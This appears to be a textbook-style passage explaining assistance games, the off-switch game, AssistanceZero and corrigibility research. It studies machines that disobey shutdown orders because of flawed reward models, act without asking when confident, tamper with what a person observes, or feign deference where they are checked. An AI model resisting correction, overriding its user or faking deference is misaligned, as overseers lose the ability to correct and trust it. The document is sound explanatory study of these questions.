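where the a's are the person's actions, the b's are the machine's, and θ stands for what the person wants. The machine begins with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to two papers, by Fern and colleagues (2014) and by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

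Suppose the assistant can reserve a flat above a bar. It has information about the bar, but not about how much Maya minds noise. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the flat is worth 4 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −6. Turning the flat down is worth 0.

| What the assistant does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Reserves the flat | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 |
| Turns it down | 0 |
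| Asks Maya, who always answers correctly | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 |

Asking Maya is worth 1.8 more than acting without asking, because she will stop the assistant only when the flat is bad for her. The assistant should therefore ask unless the interruption, or the risk of losing the flat while it waits, outweighs that gain.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same reasoning to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. The paper proves that if the person always decides correctly, the machine never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks its action could be either good or bad for the person. An ordinary machine that was certain of its objective would gain nothing from the off switch and might lose by leaving it working.

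People don't always decide correctly. If Maya gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

0.7 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 6 × e = 2.8 − 4.6e.

The assistant should still ask if she is wrong less than 39 per cent of the time. But if it becomes 95 per cent sure that she would like the flat, acting alone is worth 3.5 and asking is worth 3.8 − 4.1e, where e is the chance that she is wrong. It should then ask only if she is wrong less than about 7 per cent of the time. If it were completely sure, it would act without asking whenever there was any chance that she was wrong.

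For a bell-curve belief about the value of an action, with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

benefit of waiting = σ² × average slope − |μ| × P(person overrules the machine).

The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value to them rises. The machine therefore has more reason to wait if it is uncertain about that value and the person's decisions depend strongly on it. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery has little reason to obey if the toddler presses the off switch, because the car knows where to go and the toddler's decisions give it little information about what is good for the toddler.

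In simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to choose what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem of wrong estimates by making the machine as uncertain as possible.

Assistance games also change the incentive to deceive. A system trained on people's judgements can gain by hiding errors from them, whereas the machine in an assistance game gains only if the person is better off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Emmons and colleagues showing that such a machine may still tamper with what the person sees, even when it plays optimally.

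### From small games to Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game based on the video game Minecraft, in which a person builds a house and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

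A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, apparently because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. The new method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts what belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and a search uses these predictions to choose an action. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated a human expert built about 3 per cent and saved the person almost no work.

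Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant often learned from the correction and removed the other extra blocks.

These results show that an assistant can act sensibly while very uncertain about a person's goal. But the assistant started with the information that the goal was a house and an exact way to score progress towards it, which is much more than anyone knows about Maya's preferences. It also needed a good model of how people build. Models of people as nearly optimal builders predicted real players badly, and the best models combined planning with imitation of recorded players. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026)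 notes that finding the best joint strategy is computationally intractable in general.

### When the machine is wrong about the person

The machine asks or defers because it expects the person's answer to be informative. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a mistake in the machine's assumptions can remove this incentive. In a simplified version of Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

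The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person says. An order to stop may change its estimate of which of the two values is right, but both are higher than 1, and higher than the 0 it expects from being off. The machine causes the loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no result is better than 2, the average is negative.

Carey compares this with a machine with a fixed rule to shut down when told. The person can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The rule is useful because it works even when the reward function is wrong. But a faulty machine will avoid the off switch altogether if it finds a way to, so the rule isn't enough without some control over what else the machine can do.

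Omitted attributes can cause the same trouble without any programming error. Suppose Maya tells the assistant to turn down a cheap basement flat close to her office. If its model of her preferences includes only rent and commute, nothing in the model explains the order, and it will treat the order as a mistake. In simulations by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (*Should Robots be Obedient?*, 2017), machines that lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and people could have been better off with a machine that simply followed orders. Machines with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than machines that always obeyed. Giving the assistant too many features is therefore safer than giving it too few.

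Milli and colleagues also suggest a test in which the machine obeys every order for a while and checks how often its own model would have chosen the same action after seeing a single order. If the model's choices often differ from the orders, the model is probably missing something, and the machine should go on obeying. In their simulations, this helped when the model was missing features and did no lasting harm when it wasn't. Carey replies that a system protected against some kinds of error may still resist correction when it has other kinds. That seems right, though it is also true of most safety tests, and missing features are probably among the most common errors.

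Even a machine with no errors may sometimes have good reason not to defer. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant knows whether its code for deleting files suits old or new computers, but only the user knows which kind of computer they have.

| | Code for old computers | Code for new computers |
|---|---|---|
| User has an old computer | +3 | −5 |
| User has a new computer | −1 | +5 |

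All four cases are equally likely, and the user and the assistant can't share what they know. If the assistant always waits for permission, the user should agree only when the computer is new, and the average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and waits only with the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. Better communication never lowers the best achievable result, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will wait.

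Some researchers want a machine to defer to people however certain it is about their preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Nayebi's proposal to rank some of the machine's objectives strictly above others, so that it provably meets several conditions for accepting correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses Christiano's suggestion that training could reward deference directly and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. But the reward for deference would itself be an estimate of what people want, and a system could learn to look deferential only where someone was checking.

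A machine that always obeys can also do harm, because people sometimes give orders that are bad for them. Maya's assistant could have a fixed rule to stop whenever she tells it to, and use its estimates of her utility for everything else. If she stopped it by mistake, she might lose a good flat, but if it wrongly ignored her, she might be stuck with a bad one for a year.
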